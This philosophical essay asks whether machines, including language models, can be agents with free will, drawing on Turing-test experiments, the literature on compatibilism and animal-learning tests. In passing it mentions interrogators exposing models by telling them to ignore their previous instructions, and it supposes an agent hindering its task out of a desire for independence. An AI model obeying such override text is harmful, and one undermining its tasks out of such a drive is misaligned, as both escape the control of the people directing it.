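Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested four programs in a version of the game with one interrogator, one human witness and one program. In many earlier experiments, the interrogator talked to a single witness and decided whether it was human. The three-party version is harder for a program because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person.

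The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator exchanged text messages with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The researchers analysed 1,023 rounds, which had a median length of eight messages.

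Three of the programs were language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows handwritten rules. The researchers included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention and could recognise a weak imitation. They prompted all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background, such as recent news. For some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a "persona", with instructions to write like an introverted young person who used slang and knew about internet culture.

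A program's win rate is the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human.

| Program | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
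| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the human. When given the persona, both models passed in both groups. Without it, both did significantly worse than chance among the undergraduates. Turing's forecast amounts to a win rate of at least 30 per cent. By that standard, both models would have passed overall even without the persona, and ELIZA came quite close among the Prolific participants.

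LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates is weaker than it sounds. It won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36 to 55 per cent. The interrogators may therefore have had a modest ability to spot it that the experiment was too small to detect.

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators judged it to be the human 73 per cent of the time. If they could not tell it from a person at all, they would have chosen it about half the time, so they must have been reacting to some difference. An interrogator who always reversed her first judgement would have found the human in nearly three quarters of the games. Jones and Bergen accept that one could call this a failure of indistinguishability. They answer that real people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, and that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

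The researchers then ran a longer version, with 205 Prolific participants and 396 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent. This answers the worry that five minutes is too short, at least for games of up to 15 minutes. The same researchers ran both versions, so the longer one is not an independent replication. They also did not repeat it with undergraduates, who had been better at finding the human in the shorter games.

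### What a pass shows about agency

The interrogators mostly did not look for signs of agency, or even of intelligence. Jones and Bergen found that the interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. In explaining their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style, including details such as typing mistakes. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI system would not be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

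A program can seem human in a chat without doing anything else that an agent does, such as keeping to a plan after the conversation ends or giving up one goal for the sake of another. Shieber's calculation rules out a look-up table, but a program that converses fluently without one could still lack aims.

The effect of the persona is more informative, because both prompts gave the models the same aim but only the persona told them how to achieve it. People who wanted to seem human to a stranger would probably think of writing casually and not appearing to know too much. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did not reliably find a successful approach. Bergen says in UC San Diego's report that they could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. Choosing suitable means to an end is much closer to agency than producing a good sentence is, so this result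 counts slightly against the models being agents.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind. That is fair if the question is whether a machine can imitate a person, but the fact that the researchers supplied the strategy matters if the question is whether the machine is an agent. They tested GPT-5 only with the persona, so their results don't show whether later models can devise a strategy for themselves.

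In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that even a perfect conversation would not show understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble replies that convince them he speaks the language. The man understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer cannot understand a language merely by running a program. Some critics answer that the whole system of man and rule book understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

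The Chinese room is an objection about understanding, but it also complicates the question of agency. The man in the room is certainly acting, because he looks up rules and copies out symbols. But if a reply contains a promise or a joke, he has not made a promise or told a joke. The room therefore contains an agent, but an observer cannot tell from the replies what he is doing.

### When the signs are copied

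Searle's argument applies to any computer program, but the objection that matters most for language models depends on how engineers make them. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, writing about sentience (the capacity to feel), call it the gaming problem. When an injured animal tends its wound, that is some evidence of pain, partly because the animal has not learned from human writing how creatures in pain behave. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of such writing, so it can produce the signs of pain whether or not it feels anything.

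The same reasoning applies to signs of agency. Saying "I'd rather not" is evidence of a preference only to the extent that speakers with preferences are more likely to say it than speakers without them. If *A* is the hypothesis that a system is an agent and *S* is the sign, observing *S* multiplies the odds of *A* by P(*S* | *A*)/P(*S* | not *A*). For an unfamiliar animal that refuses food, the denominator may be small, which would make the refusal evidence of agency. For a model trained on the writing of people who often mention their preferences, the denominator may be nearly as large as the numerator, in which case the odds hardly change.

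Jones and Bergen report that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the programs. They suggest this is because the training text contains so much about subjects such as being in love. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. However, interrogators rarely used these approaches, and those who did may simply have been more skilful.

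Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a related argument about consciousness by comparing certain machines to biological mimics. Many harmless flies have yellow and black stripes because these resemble the stripes of a wasp, so the stripes aren't good evidence that a fly can sting. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that when a machine is designed to reproduce the outward signs of consciousness, we similarly can't infer that it is conscious from those signs without further argument. They would more readily attribute consciousness to an alien that behaved in a sophisticated way, because nobody had designed it to resemble humans.

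Neither argument shows that the machine lacks what it appears to have. Biologists long cited the viceroy butterfly, which looks like the poisonous monarch, as a textbook example of a harmless mimic, until experiments found that birds dislike the taste of viceroys too. Explaining the resemblance as mimicry had removed one reason to think viceroys tasted bad, but it had not shown that they were palatable.

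Babies reach for things and push them away long before they can say what they want, so comparing language models to children, who also learn to talk about their wants by copying adults, is a weak defence of the models. A better defence is that a model may be unable to predict what people with goals will write unless it develops internal states that work somewhat like goals. Learning to copy people would then have given the model at least part of what it takes to have goals. This could be true, but another good conversation would not confirm it. Investigators would need to look inside the model or find behaviour that its training text could not have taught it.

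Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner suggested testing for consciousness by keeping any discussion of it out of a system's training material and seeing whether signs of it still appear. A similar test for agency would be even harder to carry out, because stories, instructions and ordinary conversation are full of people wanting and choosing things, and removing all of that might leave little to train on.

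The gaming problem is most serious for what a model says about itself, since a program can copy a complaint of boredom without being bored. Success at a task, such as finding and fixing a software bug, is harder to dismiss as imitation because the bug really is fixed, although the program might still be following a familiar pattern without a goal of its own. This is one reason researchers now try to measure language models' preferences from patterns of choice as well as from what the models say.

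Proudfoot's reading of Turing suggests a reply to the objection. She says that if free will is response-dependent, the appearance of free will in a determined machine is no more a sham than the red look of an object whose particles have no colour. A critic can answer that observers who do not know about the machine's training are badly placed to judge, like people who have never heard that some flies look like wasps. The two sides then disagree about how much a suitable observer should know. Turing wanted the teacher to know little about the machine's workings, but the gaming problem suggests that a judge should at least know what the machine has learned from.

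### Asking people whether machines have free will

Eddy Nahmias and colleagues gave people descriptions of humanoid robots and asked about the robots' free will, responsibility, feelings and ability to reason. People who credited a robot with conscious feelings also tended to credit it with free will. This suggests that many people would be reluctant to call a machine free, however well it talked, if they thought it felt nothing.

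Such a study can show what people associate with free will. Even on Proudfoot's reading, it could not show that a machine has free will, because someone who has only read a description of a robot has had no chance to be surprised by it. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll. His game also collects people's verdicts, but only after they have questioned a particular witness. Proudfoot's condition for free will is stricter, since the verdict has to come from people who have been teaching the machine.

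A study that followed her condition would have ordinary teachers train a learning machine for some time without studying its design, then ask them whether it had originated anything. If people's verdicts are only evidence, the teachers' answers would be rather weak evidence, because people readily see minds in machines. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, a positive answer from ordinary teachers would be enough.

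He would still have to say which educators are average. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, LLaMa without its persona won 47 per cent of its games against Prolific participants but only 26 per cent against undergraduates. If two groups of teachers disagreed as much about whether a machine had originated something, it would be unclear which group's response should count.

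## A robot with many motives: a compatibilist criterion

Most compatibilists, unlike Turing as Proudfoot reads him, do not think free will depends on observers. Many hold that people act freely when their own motives move them. This suggests a different test, in which an investigator would try to establish what moves a machine and whether those motives are its own.

### What makes a motive one's own

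David Hume gave a simple version of this idea in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He defined liberty as the power to act or not to act as the will determines, so a person who has it can move or stay still as they choose. Hume thought everyone had this liberty except prisoners in chains. Determinism does not threaten it, because it requires only that the will control the action, even if something else controls the will.

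Hume's account seems to count some people as free who are not. A heroin addict who wants the drug and takes it is doing what his will determines. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt dealt with such cases by considering desires about desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. When the craving wins, the force that moves him is in a sense not his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has conflicting desires but does not care which of them wins. Frankfurt thought all animals and very young children were wantons.

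Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is only one more desire. It is unclear why it should represent the addict's own view any better than the craving does, and adding a third level of desire raises the same question. Watson distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath without seeing anything good in doing so. On his account, people are free to the extent that they act on what they value, and unfree when an urge moves them against their values.

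Frankfurt and Watson both describe agents complicated enough to be in conflict with themselves, and such conflicts can affect behaviour. An unwilling addict might give his wages to a friend on payday so that he cannot spend them on heroin. This makes most sense if one of his motives is to defeat another, but someone who saw only the money change hands would not know that.

### Sloman's design distinctions

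Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on artificial intelligence, came to think that the question of free will was badly framed. Sloman (1974), in *Physicalism and the Bogey of Determinism*, argued that any coherent notion of free will is compatible with determinism and in fact depends on it. In a later essay, *How to Dispose of the Free Will Issue*, he proposed to stop asking whether a system has free will at all. The question assumes one dividing line between systems that have it and systems that lack it. Sloman found many smaller differences, each of which an engineer could build into a machine or leave out. They include:

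- whether the system can hold several motives at once and compare them;
- whether all its motives come from one top-level goal, such as winning a game, or from independent sources such as thirst, curiosity and ambition;
- whether experience can change the sources of its motives;
- whether the system can examine and change those sources itself;
- whether the approval or disapproval of others can change them;
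- whether it settles conflicts by adding up numbers or by applying rules, some of which it has learned.

Sloman thought that once investigators know where a system stands on all these points, they have nothing left to find out about its free will. The history of biology offers some support for this approach. Biologists made progress mainly by explaining metabolism, heredity and development rather than by debating the meaning of "life", as luccogzest points out in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*. But people also want to know whom they may fairly blame, and a list of design differences does not show which ones matter for that.

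The claim that motives have independent sources has most influenced the idea of a robot with many motives. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) argue that no single top-level goal could explain human behaviour, because people have several motivators that do not derive from one another. Sloman defines a motivator as any mechanism or representation that tends to produce, modify or select actions in the light of beliefs. Some motivators generate new motives and others compare existing ones. People cannot plan for a large set of motives at once or be in two places at the same time, so they also need a way to decide which motives to deal with first.

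*Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudouin and Wright, 1994) describes a project that tried to work out what a system would need to manage many motives. Its goals and preferences might be unrelated and at different stages of processing. The motives interact because they compete for limited time and attention, so a list of separate needs would not be enough.

### Choosing by consequences

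John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", began from a much simpler system. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. The agent first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then takes the action whose result it prefers. For two actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ in a situation *s*, the rule is:

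Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he is richer. One action would leave John with $2 million and another with $1 million, so he takes the first. This rule completely determines his choice, but to apply it he must consider an action he will not take. McCarthy thinks the human sensation of free will arises when people can observe the stage of their own thinking after they have identified their options but before they have chosen.

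An earlier paper by McCarthy (2000) explains how a completely determined system could be able to do something it will not do. To find out what one part of a system can do, an investigator imagines disconnecting that part's output and sending her own signals down the same line. If some sequence of signals would bring about a result, the part can bring it about. Suppose part A is going to send 2 to part B, which starts at 0 and adds whatever it receives. B will go to 2 and never be at 1. But if A had sent 1, B would have gone to 1, so A can put B at 1 but won't.

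By this definition, even a thermostat can leave the heating off in a freezing room. McCarthy therefore distinguishes what a system can do from what it knows it can do. He says a car has no free will, a chess program has a minimal kind because it considers alternatives, and a human being has a lot. The program usually scores its moves one at a time, while a human player can also think about the whole set of moves and may try to leave an opponent few good ones.

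Sloman distinguishes systems by whether their motives come from independent sources. A chess program is on the simpler side because all its motives come from the goal of winning. McCarthy, by contrast, requires only one preference, as long as the program compares the consequences of its possible moves.

This comparison has to take place inside the system. A program for noughts and crosses could choose its moves by looking ahead at their results or by finding them in a stored table, and it would play the same either way. McCarthy ascribed free will only to the program that looks ahead, much as Block denied intelligence to his look-up table machine. McCarthy still thought that behaviour could provide evidence, and he proposed an experiment with apes.

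An ape moves a lever left or right to decide which side of a shelf a prize falls from. An adjustable baffle then deflects the prize either to the ape or to a rival. With one baffle, the ape could learn which lever position goes with which setting. McCarthy therefore suggested a series of six baffles, which have 2⁶ or 64 combinations of settings. The ape would practise on 32 of them and then face the other 32. An ape that had only memorised the practice combinations would have to guess, and would have about a 0.35 per cent chance of getting at least 24 right. Success would suggest that the ape could follow the prize's path in its mind, although it might instead have found a general rule about how the baffles combine.

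### The argument for a test

These ideas can be put together into an argument for a behavioural test of free agency:

1. Free agency consists in action that comes from many interacting motives of the agent's own.
2. A system organised in this way behaves differently from one that is not.
3. A test can detect the difference.
4. Therefore a machine that passes the test is a free agent, and so an agent.

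Step 1 combines Sloman's idea of independent sources of motivation with Frankfurt and Watson's requirement that the motives be the agent's own. Sloman would probably reject this step, since he wanted to stop asking what free agency consists in. The step defines free agency by how a system is organised, so passing the test could only be evidence that a machine is organised in the right way. The strength of that evidence depends on steps 2 and 3, and a simple robot shows the problems with them.

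### Three needs or one number

Suppose a robot has three needs and scores how far each is from being satisfied. Its deficits are 70 points for charge, 20 for warmth and 50 for novelty. Its designers decided that warmth should count double. The robot can do one thing at a time and always does whatever would remove the most points.

Recharging would reduce the charge deficit from 70 to 30, a relief of 40 points. Exploring would reduce the novelty deficit from 50 to 15, a relief of 35. Warming itself would reduce the warmth deficit from 20 to 5, a relief of 15 that counts as 30. So the robot recharges. If an experimenter fills most of the battery, leaving a charge deficit of only 10, recharging can relieve at most 10 points, and the robot explores instead.

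An observer might conclude that the robot had several competing motives and acted on curiosity once its battery was nearly full. But a second robot could behave identically with a single aim. Its designers program it to minimise *N* = *c* + 2*w* + *n*, where *c*, *w* and *n* are the deficits in charge, warmth and novelty.

| Action | *N* afterwards, starting from 160 | *N* afterwards, with the battery nearly full, starting from 100 |
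|---|---|---|
| Recharge | **120** | 90 |
| Explore | 125 | **65** |
| Warm itself | 130 | 70 |

The second robot also recharges first and then explores. The two robots will make the same choice in every other situation too, because the fall in *N* always equals the relief that the first robot calculates. Nobody could tell from their choices which robot had three motives and which had one.

The same problem arises with other numbers. If an agent can rank a finite set of options consistently, a single utility function can represent the ranking by giving each option a number. So a single motive could have produced the same choices, however many motives actually produced them.

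Inconsistent choices are more revealing. Imagine a third robot that chooses between each pair of options by a majority vote of its three needs. The need for charge ranks recharging first, exploring second and warming last, because the heater drains the battery. The need for warmth ranks warming first, then recharging, because the charger gives off some heat, then exploring. The need for novelty ranks exploring first, then warming, because the heater is in a less familiar room, then recharging. Recharging beats exploring, exploring beats warming, and warming beats recharging, each by two votes to one. No fixed utility function could produce this cycle. But a cycle might also come from one motive and a faulty comparison. It would also be odd to deny that a robot was a free agent because its motives worked well together.

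### Making a reward less wanted

The robot's switch from recharging to exploring has an even simpler explanation. A fixed rule, "recharge if the charge deficit is above 50, otherwise explore", would have produced it without comparing outcomes. Psychologists face the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it, or the sight of the lever may trigger a habit.

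The devaluation test separates these explanations by making an outcome less desirable to an animal and checking whether the animal immediately stops working for it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic version in 1981. Their rats received two kinds of food pellet, one for pressing a lever and the other regardless of what they did. Later, with the lever removed, the experimenters repeatedly made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until the rats refused it. They then returned the lever but delivered no pellets.

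Rats pressed the lever less if they had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn by pressing it than if they had come to dislike the pellets they used to get for free. Both groups had been ill, so general sickness does not explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the final test that pressing now produced something nasty, because pressing produced nothing. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

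With more training, however, an action can become a habit. In experiments Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. A pass therefore applies only to a particular action at a particular stage of training, and the same rat may later fail with the same lever.

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson used such results to propose two criteria for when an animal's action is intentional. An action meets the desire criterion if it depends on how much the animal currently wants the outcome, which the devaluation test is designed to show. It meets the belief criterion if it depends on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome.

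Experimenters can test whether an action rests on a belief about its effect by changing that effect. Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, then made water just as likely to arrive when they did not press. The rats pressed much less. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a "looking-glass" world where a food bowl retreated twice as fast as they ran towards it. They could reach the bowl only by running away from it, which made it follow and catch up with them, but they kept chasing it. Heyes and Dickinson took this to mean that a chick's approach to food, however purposeful it looks, may not rest on any belief about what approaching achieves.

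Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that failure in such a strange world is weak evidence about chicks in a normal one. An animal might have a belief and still be slow to give it up, especially if the belief has been correct everywhere its ancestors lived. Their objection weakens the case against the chicks but does not affect the case for the rats.

An animal's needs may not directly determine what it wants. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then tested them when they were full. They did not press any less unless they had previously eaten that food on a full stomach. Apparently, a rat has to learn by eating the food when full that it is less attractive then. The robot with three deficits is simpler, because a change in its battery level immediately changes the value of recharging.

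In a similar experiment, a robot would first learn that a red button brings charge and a blue button brings heat. The experimenter would then take it away from the buttons, fill its battery, and return it with both buttons disconnected. If the robot pressed red less but pressed blue as often as before, a fixed habit of pressing buttons could not explain its behaviour. Warming it instead of charging it should have the opposite effect. The two results would show that the robot valued charge and heat separately and knew which button produced which.

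This shows more than the robot's choices alone did, but a learning robot that minimised *N* would also pass. Filling the battery reduces *c*, so pressing red would no longer lower *N* by much, while the value of pressing blue stays the same. The devaluation test can show that an action depends on a particular outcome and its current value, but not whether the values come from independent motives or a single formula, whether the robot cares which of its motives wins, or how it came to have those motives.

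Investigators could look inside the robot for separate mechanisms and switch them off one at a time. Even then, someone might describe the three mechanisms as one motive with three parts, or the three terms of the formula as three motives. Sloman's distinctions replace the question of how many motives the robot has with questions that have clearer answers, such as whether experience can change one source of motivation without changing the others.

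### A ladder of tests for volition

In *Assessing Machine Volition*, Chadderdon proposes a scale instead of a pass-or-fail test. He is a compatibilist, but he prefers the word "volition" to "free will" because it suggests less metaphysics. He defines volition as the capacity for adaptive decision-making. An investigator starts at the bottom of the scale and asks one question for each level. The system's place on the scale is the last level reached before the first "no".

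| Level | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | None; everything starts here | Rocks, cups |
| 0.1 | Does it move or act without an obvious push from outside? | Clocks, wind-up dolls |
| 0.2 | Do its surroundings change what it does? | Running car engines |
| 1.0 | Does it seem to be trying to approach or avoid something? | Thermostats, heat-seeking missiles |
| 1.1 | Does it have different goals in different conditions? | Single-celled organisms, insects, Pac-Man ghosts |
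| 2.0 | Does it develop new and useful ways of approaching or avoiding things? | Simple animals that learn preferences |
| 2.1 | Can it do a task that requires working memory? | Animals that can keep an item in mind |
| 2.2 | Can it do a task that requires long-term memory? | Animals that remember facts or events |
| 2.3 | Can it evaluate several possibilities without acting on them? | Animals that find their way through complex spaces |
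| 3.0 | Does it send social signals and respond to them selectively? | Rats, dogs, horses |
| 3.1 | Can it pick up objects and move them around? | Monkeys, apes |
| 3.2 | Does it use a language with syntax as well as meaning? | People before writing |
| 3.3 | Does it store knowledge in symbols outside itself? | Modern people |

The question about different goals, at level 1.1, is the closest to a test for many motives. Chadderdon requires that one condition activate one set of goals and another condition activate a different set. The ghosts in the video game Pac-Man meet this requirement with only two modes, since they chase the player but run away after the player eats a special pellet. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poisons is on the same level, as is the robot with three deficits, which learns nothing. Having more than one motive therefore ranks low on this scale, and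 most of the later levels concern what a system can learn, remember and work out.

Tests at the lower levels require little more than observing behaviour. A test for level 2.1 might require an animal to learn that a shock follows some time after a tone has ended, which it can do only by keeping the tone in mind. For level 2.2, Chadderdon cites scrub jays, which remember where they hid food and do not return to perishable food after it has probably spoiled. He admits that behaviour may not show whether a system has reached level 2.3, because working memory and learning from rewards can together produce cunning behaviour without deliberation. An investigator might have to look inside the system for a repeated pattern of consulting memory and evaluating the result before acting. This pattern is close to the comparison of consequences that McCarthy requires for free will.

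The rule of stopping at the first "no" gives strange results for computers. A chess program evaluates possible moves without making them, which level 2.3 requires. Yet Chadderdon says it could belong at level 0.0, with rocks, because it often sits idle until someone presses a key. A language-model agent that waits for a request would get the same score, although it uses language and may save notes for later, as levels 3.2 and 3.3 require. Its owner could get it past level 0.1 by setting a timer to start it every morning, but the timer seems unlikely to make that much difference to its volition.

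The answers to all the questions about a system would be more informative than its rank. A rank is useful only if the abilities come in a fixed order, as Chadderdon thinks they roughly do in animals, but engineers can add them to a machine in any order.

### Is a collection of motives enough?

An incompatibilist will reject step 1. *Fisher's Argument* describes a critic's response to Sloman and the philosopher Margaret Boden, who had both claimed that artificial intelligence could help to reconcile free action with science. The critic argued that nothing in artificial intelligence could do this, because scientific knowledge requires necessity while free action requires possibility. McCarthy would answer that a determined machine does have possibilities in his sense of "can". But the critic presumably means the stronger kind of possibility that many incompatibilists require, which no test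 of motives could show.

Compatibilists have their own reason to doubt step 1. An office building could have sensors for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, and a controller that compares the three problems, gives one of them double weight, and then heats the air, dries it or opens the vents. The calculation is the same as the robot's, but hardly anyone would call the building a free agent.

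A defender of step 1 could say that the building has a tiny amount of free agency. This is less absurd if freedom comes in degrees, and McCarthy thought it would be interesting to design the simplest possible system that had any. The defender could also reply that the building cannot acquire new motives or examine the ones it has. This is true, but the robot in the example can't do so either, and the defender would then be relying more on Sloman's other distinctions than on the number of motives. Finally, the defender could say that the three targets belong to the people in the building, not to the building, but would then have to explain what makes a motive one's own.

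### Motives that a designer installed

Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, argues that robots cannot be moral agents because they can make decisions only on the basis of what people programmed them to do. A robot's desire for novelty would then really be its designer's desire for it to explore. Philosophers make a similar objection to compatibilism in general by imagining people whose motives come from a manipulator.

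Derk Pereboom's version, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), has four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills someone for selfish reasons, after reasoning that meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He does what he wants, he approves of the desire he acts on, and he could have responded to good reasons not to kill. Only the cause of his selfishness varies:

1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment by remote control.
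2. Neuroscientists created him and programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him strictly to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up normally in a world where earlier events determine everything.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the remote-control case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make him responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic case either.

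Compatibilists have replied in two ways. Some find an important difference between the cases. Plum under remote control, for example, may not be reasoning with a mechanism of his own. Michael McKenna instead starts with the ordinary case. He argues that it is not obvious that a normal person in a deterministic world lacks responsibility, so if the differences between the cases don't matter, it is not obvious that the manipulated Plum lacks it either. Frankfurt likewise accepted that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what the character led to.

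Alfred Mele gives examples of two kinds of manipulation. In one, Ann is a very hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth is equally gifted but has other interests, until their dean has her brainwashed overnight to have exactly Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as happy about it, but her new values don't seem to be her own as Ann's are. In the other example, a goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom in a deterministic world. She knows it will become a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Nobody interferes with Ernie after the egg is made. Mele uses this story to set out a case against compatibilism, but he does not commit to its conclusion.

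A newly built robot is more like Ernie than Beth, because it had no earlier values for its designers to overwrite. If they later retrained it to want different things, its situation would be more like Beth's. If they adjusted its motives by radio whenever they disliked what it was about to do, it would be like Plum under remote control. The objection that someone programmed the robot can therefore describe three different situations, and it is much weaker in some than in others.

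In *Artificial Free Will*, Delarivière argues that an agent need not be the ultimate source of its actions. On his account, agents gradually form themselves by evaluating and revising what they do, until their actions reliably match their intentions. An outsider then has less and less reason to look for earlier causes. *The Ultimate Source* makes a related point about causes in general: "Events have long causal histories, not single true causes." Someone may run into a burning orphanage because of her decision, her upbringing and natural selection, and none of these explanations rules out the others.

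The designer can be responsible too. Delarivière imagines that Lee Harvey Oswald tells a friend about his plan to shoot the president and the friend gives him a gun. The friend has his own responsibility, which does not reduce Oswald's. By this reasoning, a robot and its designer could both be responsible for the same act, provided that holding each responsible could influence how each behaves.

Pereboom could reply that Plum may also have spent years evaluating himself by standards the neuroscientists gave him. Gradual self-formation explains how a robot might end up different from what its designers expected, but someone who thinks the programmed Plum is not responsible will think the same of the robot. The two sides disagree about whether the origin of a motive matters once the agent can examine and change it, and no experiment on robots would settle that disagreement.

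If Mele is right about Beth, an investigator would also need to know her history. After the brainwashing, Beth and Ann have the same values and would behave the same way in any experiment, and a scan of their current psychology would not distinguish them either. A robot's history might be easier to learn than a person's, since its makers can keep records of how they trained it.

### Agents with one motive, and motives that do not show

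An agent does not need many motives. Greedy John wants only money, but he still acts, and he compares the results of his actions before choosing. On the standard theory of action, one desire and a suitable belief are enough. Many motives may be necessary for some kinds of freedom, since an agent with only one desire has no other desire to weigh against it. But a machine that fails the test may still be an agent.

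Step 2 has exceptions for a different reason. A paralysed person may have as many motives as anyone else but be unable to act on them, and would fail any test that relied on movement. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence even about whether a system has the organisation that step 1 describes.

Step 3 is hardest to defend for language-model agents. If an agent compiling a report learns that nobody needs it any more and stops, its behaviour depends on the value of the outcome, much as the rats' did. But the report mattered only because a user had asked for it, and the training text contains many examples of people abandoning pointless work, so stopping would be compatible with a single motive, to carry out instructions, or with none. It would be better evidence if the agent hindered its task by acting on a motive that neither its instructions nor its training had supplied, such as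 a desire for independence.

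## Hadley's alien visitor: responding to a challenge

The physicist Mark Hadley proposed a test centered on a desire for independence in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* (2018). He imagines that a rocket lands on Earth and a figure in a spacesuit climbs out, and he asks how anyone could tell whether it is a free agent like a human being or an automaton programmed by an advanced alien race.

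Hadley chose an alien because people already have firm opinions about familiar things. Writing in The Conversation, he remarks that most people would assume, without evidence, that his brother has free will and his computer does not. Few people would be so sure about the visitor. He therefore requires any test for free will to work on the alien. Examiners could then try it on dolphins, computers and humans, and humans should pass any credible test. Without such a test, he thinks, it is little more than prejudice to say that a pickpocket at a fairground has free will and a mechanical figure there does not.

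Asking the alien whether it has free will would not help, since a programmer could easily make it say yes. Looking for unpredictable behaviour would not help either, because even clockwork can be unpredictable.

### Why behaviour cannot reveal indeterminism

Hadley distinguishes the abstract concept of free will, decision-making not governed by deterministic laws, from the phenomenon of free will, the common experience of being able to do otherwise. He thinks people often mistake the experience for evidence of indeterminism. It is poor evidence because people do not reliably know how they make decisions. In one stage trick, for example, a magician offers a volunteer two envelopes, one containing £100. The volunteer seems to choose freely but always picks the empty one.

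Hadley uses the example of a fairground figure to show that behaviour cannot provide the evidence either. When someone inserts a coin, the figure pours a cup of tea, then either drinks it or leaves it. One cog can make the figure drink every other time, and a second can reverse the outcome every seventh time. Ten cogs with ten gear ratios each would allow ten billion internal states. An outside observer could not then predict the figure's behaviour in practice, but an engineer who knew the design and every cog's position could.

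Suppose the figure instead uses a truly random quantum process. Someone could record the results and cut the same sequence into the teeth of a wheel, and a second figure with this wheel would make the same decisions. A wheel with 20 positions could produce any of the 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of 20 yes-or-no decisions. Hadley concludes that no conceivable test of an agent's decisions could distinguish an indeterministic agent from a complicated automaton.

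He accepts that physicists can rule out ordinary classical mechanisms in experiments on entangled particles, which are pairs whose properties remain linked even when far apart. But these experiments need very special conditions, and he finds it inconceivable that such conditions exist inside a human head.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *PHYS771 Lecture 18* that an undetermined choice need not be random, because "random" implies that each option has a probability. This distinction does not make a test possible, since a wheel could reproduce a record of undetermined choices whether or not they had probabilities. But a random process could also produce any finite sequence by luck, so no record can prove that an agent's decisions were determined either. Hadley may be right that behaviour gives no evidence for indeterministic free will, but that would not show that nobody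 has it.

### The right-handed signature

Hadley's own test is how something responds when challenged to depart from its usual behavior. For example, a right-handed woman signs her name with her right hand almost every time, and anyone who had watched her do it a thousand times would confidently predict that she will use it again. But if someone challenges her to show that she could do otherwise, she may well pick up the pen with her left hand.

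Hadley calls an action exceptional if it is rare and has no apparent value to the agent, or even does some harm. Taking such an action in response to a challenge is more informative than choosing between tea and coffee, because it would be so unlikely without the challenge. He suggests challenging the alien to put its hand near a flame. One response would prove little, so the examiner should repeat the test and check whether challenges change what the alien does. If the alien always acted sensibly regardless of the challenges, Hadley expects people would regard it as an automaton.

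Examiners also need to know what happens without a challenge. Hadley suggests that some superstitions come from misusing the test. People ask a god to calm a storm, the storm dies down, and they conclude that something heard them and chose to respond. Comparing these storms with storms nobody prayed about would correct the mistake.

### Adding a desire for independence

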